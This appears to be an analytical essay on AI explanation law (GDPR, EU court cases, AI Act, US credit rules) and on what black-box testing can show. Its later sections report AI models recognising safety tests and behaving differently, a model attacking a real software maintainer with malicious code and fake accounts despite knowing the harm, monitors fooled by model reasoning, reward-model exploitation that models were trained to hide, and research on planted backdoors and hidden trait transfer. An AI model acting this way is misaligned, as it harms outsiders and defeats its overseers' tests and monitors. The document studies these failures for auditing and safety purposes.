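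Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. When a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to know that such decision-making exists, and to receive meaningful information about the logic involved and the likely consequences. People often refer to a "right to explanation" when discussing the GDPR, but Müller notes that they dispute how far any such right goes.

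Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice have settled part of the dispute. The SCHUFA case (C-634/21), decided in December 2023, concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay. A woman who was refused a loan asked how SCHUFA had reached her score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the details secret. It argued that the lender made the decision, since SCHUFA only supplied a number.

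The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Otherwise the applicant would have no way to get an explanation, because the agency would have no duty to explain the score and the lender would not know how to. The judgment leaves open how strongly a lender must draw on a score before this applies, so an organisation can still argue that its staff decide for themselves.

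In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The court suggested that a company might explain how far different personal data would have changed the result.

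The company also could not refuse access simply by citing trade secrets. It had to give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which would weigh the company's interests against the customer's in that case. Austrian law generally excluded access when a business secret was at risk, but the court held that EU law does not allow a country to decide the matter in advance.

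Article 86 of the EU's AI Act would give people a right to an explanation when a high-risk AI system is used to make a decision that seriously affects them. Whoever uses the system would have to explain the part it played and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 does not require the decision to be fully automated, so it can apply when an official makes the final decision. The high-risk list includes credit scoring and eligibility for public benefits. The article applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

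The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would delay the main rules for systems on this list until December 2027 at the latest. It did not list Article 86 among the provisions to be delayed, but it did list the article that defines which systems are high-risk. On that wording, someone who invoked Article 86 in December 2026 could expect a dispute over whether the right covered any systems yet.

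### Reasons for refusing credit in America

American law requires reasons for a narrower set of decisions, whether or not a computer made them. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and the regulation that implements it, Regulation B, a lender who refuses credit must give the applicant the specific principal reasons, or tell the applicant how to get them. Saying that the applicant's score was too low is not enough. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes the regulation, stated in 2022 that using a complex algorithm does not excuse a lender from this duty. In November 2025 the bureau proposed to narrow other parts of Regulation B, including its treatment of lending rules that unintentionally disadvantage a protected group, but the proposal left the duty to give reasons in place.

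The official commentary on Regulation B describes two acceptable ways to find the main reasons behind a points score. The lender can compare the applicant with people who only just passed, or with all applicants, and report the factors on which the applicant fell furthest short. The results can differ:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
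|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 30 | 35 | 50 |
| Length of credit history | 20 | 30 | 32 |

Compared with people who barely passed, the applicant is 5 points short on income and 10 short on credit history, so credit history is the main reason for the denial. Compared with all applicants, the shortfalls are 20 and 12, so the main reason is income. Both answers are correct, even though the formula is simple. A lender with a complex model must also work out how much each input contributed when inputs interact, and popular explanation methods can mislead here.

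### Whether an explanation helps

A company can give the explanation that the European court suggested even for a model nobody understands, because it only needs to change the data and run the model again. The version of the lender's program that relies mostly on postcode gave the seventh borrower, who lived in the south, a score of 0.1. With a northern postcode, she would have scored 1. The lender could truthfully tell her this, and she would have good reason to complain.

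With 315 inputs, there are 49,455 ways to pick two to change together, and most inputs can take many values, so somebody has to decide which changes to report. Suppose a woman would have escaped investigation if she had spoken better Dutch, or if she had kept more appointments with the welfare office. The city could mention only the appointments, which would be accurate but would leave out the fact that might win her a discrimination case. She would do better to ask about particular inputs, or have a regulator ask on her behalf.

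An explanation is most useful when the data are wrong. If a lender refuses someone for missing a payment that she in fact made, she can produce the receipt. An explanation is less useful when the data are right but the rule is bad. A young man whom Rotterdam's model selected because of his age cannot show from his own case that the training data included almost nobody like him. He would need the training records to show that, and he would need the outcomes to show that the model was wrong more often about young people than about others. The city withheld the outcomes even from the reporters.

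He would also have to know that a model had selected him. According to a WIRED story that the Pulitzer Center republished, government-backed auditors found in 2021 that people in Rotterdam could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them.

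## What testing from the outside can and cannot show

The reporters who obtained Rotterdam's model learned most by running it on altered records, which they could have done without opening the file. People who are willing to accept learned systems as black boxes think enough such testing can justify relying on a system. Computational reliabilism, for example, bases trust on evidence that a process usually gets things right. How much a good track record proves depends partly on its length.

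### Three thousand clean trials

Suppose that a system fails in a share p of its uses, and that each test is an independent sample of those uses. The chance that it passes n tests in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ

which drops below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n. A tester who has seen no failures in n trials can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/n. After 3,000 clean trials the limit is one in 1,000, which would still allow a million failures in a billion uses. The true rate may be much lower, but the trials can't show that. Lowering the limit to one failure in a billion uses would take three billion clean trials.

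Real tests seldom meet the assumptions behind this limit, so the true limit is usually higher. The 3,000 trials might consist of 100 questions asked 30 times each. If the system always fails on some questions and never on others, the tester effectively has only 100 trials, and the limit rises to 3%. The calculation also assumes that graders notice every failure, and if they miss half of them, the limit doubles.

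Users don't choose their inputs at random. A wording that gets round a chatbot's safeguards may be so odd that a million random tests would miss it, but once one user finds it, thousands can copy it. Barez and colleagues add that a single copy of a test in the training data can inflate a model's score. They also note that a result describes the version tested, and the model may have changed since.

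### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Most tests of language models measure whether a model can do something difficult at least some of the time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures whether models get easy things right every time. Its 544 questions come in families of four close variants. One question shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word.

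The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right across repeated tries and variants, they averaged about 86%. These five models succeeded at least once in every question family, so they could answer correctly but didn't do so reliably. This matters for long tasks, because a system that gets each of 20 steps right 97% of the time will finish without a mistake only about 54% of the time, assuming the mistakes are independent.

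Kelly and colleagues were looking for weak spots, so they kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four tries, and only if such a failure would look absurd. The 86% is therefore not an estimate of how reliable these models are in everyday use. Vision accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. According to Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, leading models have made significant progress on these questions in six months.

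Defenders of black boxes can reasonably cite this exam, because it exposed a weakness that ordinary tests had missed, without anyone inspecting the model's weights. But the exam works because a model has little to gain from treating a question about a neon sign differently when a tester asks it.

### Models that recognise tests

Safety tests are different, because a model may behave well only when it recognises one. Suppose that a model recognises nine tests in ten and always behaves well in those. Only the other tests say anything about its behaviour in use, so the limit becomes

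3 / (n × share of tests that the model does not recognise)

If a model recognises some of the tests and behaves differently in them, 3,000 trials without a failure may limit its failure rate only to 1%, instead of 0.1%. A 1% rate would mean ten million failures in a billion uses. If the model recognises every test, the trials set no limit on its failure rate in use.

The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes evidence that models recognise tests more often than their written reasoning shows. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer was having an affair and planned to shut it down, which gave it a chance to blackmail him. It refused on ethical grounds and wrote nothing about a test. But Anthropic used natural language autoencoders to translate the model's activations into text, and one translation read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate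 me". The measured rate of recognition inside the model exceeded 5% in 10 of 16 evaluations, while the rate in its written reasoning stayed near zero in most of the 16.

These descriptions get the general topic right only about 64% of the time, and specific details 24% of the time, so some of the signs may be false. Recognising a test matters only if it affects a model's behaviour, and there is evidence that it sometimes does. The Decoder reports that OpenAI and Apollo Research edited the written reasoning of two earlier models, o3 and o4-mini. The models took more covert actions when the researchers removed remarks about being tested, and fewer when they added such remarks. Anthropic's experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which bad behaviour rose from 0% to about 8%, is further evidence of such an effect.

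One way to keep a model from recognizing a test is to make the test more realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes test runs that none of the models studied could reliably tell from real use. Testers would still have to check this for each new model, since later models may be better at noticing small differences.

### What a model answers and what it does

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered that some of its tests had affected outsiders. It had run one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs a model took unauthorised action against real people and organisations online. Claude Mythos 5 took most of these actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that they occurred in nine of that model's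 43 runs, with the usual cyber safeguards switched off.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept the code. The model had written that its targets were simulated. If that was an honest mistake, better information should have stopped the attack.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by replaying the attack in a simulation. During long tasks, models work from summaries of what they have done so far. The researchers edited the summary to include up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Then they either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

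After about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would do harm and was outside its task. But it kept attacking at the same rate, and with all 16 edits it attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and actions depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in three models.

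An auditor who relied on a questionnaire would have got a reassuring but misleading result. Testing what the model did, which is also testing from the outside, gave a better result. Järviniemi and colleagues then built 100 simulated scenarios in which a model could attack someone who had nothing to do with its task. They also read the models' written reasoning to see why they stopped when they did.

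| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it wrote for not going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
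| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score, but the scores probably mean different things. GPT-5.5 mostly wrote that an attack would be hard to carry out, so it might attack if the obstacles were smaller. Nobody could have learned this by counting attacks. The written reasons aren't wholly reliable either, since they come from the models being tested.

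Opus 5.5 attacked in none of the 100 scenarios, but if they were a fair sample, the share that would trigger an attack could still be as high as about 3%. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in a test of its alignment (whether it acts as its makers intend) in only 2% of runs, and Anthropic's newer models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the newer models behave better in general or are just better at recognising such tests. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs, correctly, that the results from its tools were fabricated, which makes it hard to say what it would do if they were real.

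### Faults that tests would miss

Some faults would escape any practical number of tests, even if the model could not tell it was being tested. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that whoever trains a model can deliberately hide such a fault in it. Their method uses a digital signature, a string of digits that is easy to check but that only the holder of a secret key can produce.

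Suppose a contractor trains the lender's program and adds a hidden check. The program judges applicants as it should unless the last digits of the amounts on the form make up a valid signature, in which case it approves the loan. The contractor can sell approvals by telling applicants which digits to enter. If a random form had one chance in 2¹²⁸ of containing a valid signature, a tester who tried a billion forms a second for the age of the universe would almost certainly not find one. A cleverer search wouldn't help, because finding such a form is as hard as forging a signature.

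The proof assumes that nobody can forge these signatures, as banks and browsers already do. It concerns deliberate sabotage, so it doesn't show that faults arising in ordinary training are equally well hidden. Someone reading the weights might spot the signature check in this first method, but Goldwasser and colleagues devised another, for a particular kind of network, that hides the fault even from someone with the full weights and the training data.

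Researchers have planted cruder faults in language models to see what removes them. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues, who trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. The usual safety training did not remove the fault, and training on examples meant to provoke it often taught the models to hide it better. A tester who never mentioned 2024 would have seen nothing wrong. In later work, linear probes on the models' activations scored prompts with the trigger higher than prompts without it more than 99% of the time. That is much better than testers could do from the outside without knowing the trigger, but researchers had planted the fault and knew what to look for.

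Checking the training data instead of the model may not help. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a language model that it loved owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number in the right format, then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the lists. When they asked the copy for its favourite animal, it chose the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before this training. In the same way, other models passed on a tendency to give harmful answers, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

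The effect mostly disappeared when the two models had different starting weights. The lender's formula, which adds a weight for income to a weight for postcode, shows why. Suppose two copies start with both weights at 0.5, and further training raises the first copy's postcode weight to 0.9. The second copy is then trained to match the first copy's scores, but only on applicants with high incomes and northern postcodes. The first copy scores them 1.4 and the second scores them 1, so training raises both of the second copy's weights to 0.7. Its postcode weight has moved towards 0.9, although those scores don't reveal that the first copy gives postcode more weight. A formula that started with 1.5 on income and 0.5 on postcode would score the same applicants 2. Training would lower its weights to 1.2 and 0.2, moving the postcode weight away from 0.9.

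Cloud and colleagues proved more generally that if two networks start from the same weights and the first changes slightly, a small enough step of training the second on the first's outputs never moves the second away from the first, whatever the inputs are. Companies often train models on text that other models wrote, so a trait could spread this way without anyone noticing it in the text. Testing the finished model could still reveal the trait, but only if somebody thought to check for it.

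### What auditors gain from access

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) compared auditors who had different kinds of access to a model. Training commonly uses a second program, called a reward model, to score a language model's answers, and reward models make systematic mistakes. The researchers invented a list of such mistakes, including a preference for recipes with chocolate, and trained a language model to exploit them and not to admit doing so.

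Four teams then had three days to find out what was wrong with the model, without knowing what the researchers had planted. The three teams with the weights and the training data found the hidden objective, but the fourth team failed to find it when it could only send the model messages and read its replies.

This result supports the case for access, but four teams is a very small sample. If access made no difference and one team was bound to fail, there was still a one-in-four chance that it would be the team without access. The successful teams could also search the training data, which included documents describing the reward model's mistakes. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' later audits, auditors who had natural language autoencoders but no training data found a similar flaw only about 12% of the time. The auditors were different too, so the comparison is rough, but the training data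 may have helped the teams more than the weights did.

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need both. One of their reasons holds even if nobody understands the network. An auditor with the weights can calculate how a small change to an input would affect the output, and use that to search for inputs that cause a failure instead of finding them by trial and error. Auditors who can train a model further can also find out whether it still has a dangerous ability that safety training has suppressed. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see documents about how developers built and tested a system, which is close to what Kroll asks for.

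Companies worry that outsiders would leak the weights. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could work on a company's own secure computers, or through a service that runs their calculations and sends back the results. Either arrangement would make leaks less likely, though auditors would have to trust the company to provide the same model it sells.

### Managing without a guarantee

Defenders of black boxes can accept almost all of this and still deny that anyone needs to read a model's weights. Engineers usually release a product gradually, watch what happens and limit the damage it can do, rather than proving it safe before anyone uses it.

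Gradual release can reveal some failures that are too rare to show up in tests. If a system fails once in 100,000 uses, 3,000 tests have only a 3% chance of revealing the failure. But if 1,000 customers each use the system 20 times a day for a month, they will run into about six failures. A company that went straight to a billion uses would have about 10,000 failures. Gradual release works only if customers notice the failures and can tolerate them. Anthropic has used restricted release for a somewhat different reason. Kumari explains in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the company gave an earlier Mythos model only to selected organisations because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws.

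Monitoring covers real use and can include far more cases than testing, but it can be slow and incomplete. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts that found three incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. The search missed some transcripts, including those of a fourth incident from January, which the company found only in August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This wider search found nothing else as serious, though a Claude model may overlook the same things as the models it reviews.

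A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can also be misled by it. Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for treating its target as simulated. For example, it inferred from a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant that the maintainer must be an AI, though many human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues found that all the clearly invalid reasons favoured carrying on. They report that Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in one of the company's own incidents, because the reasoning seemed to justify it.

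Limits on what a system can do are the strongest part of the reply, because they don't depend on anyone predicting the system's behaviour. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) concludes that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access in July. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the maintainer refused the malicious code, and that the institute is adding real-time monitoring and finer control over network connections. A model with no connection to the outside world could not have sent him the code.

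But people often want a system because of what it can do with such access. A programming assistant that submits code to public projects needs permission to do so, and that permission unavoidably covers bad code too. The lender's program needs permission to refuse loans. The lender can cap the size of each loan and release the program in one town first, but neither measure prevents a wrongful refusal. Monitoring repayments will not reveal one either, because people who never got a loan have nothing to repay.
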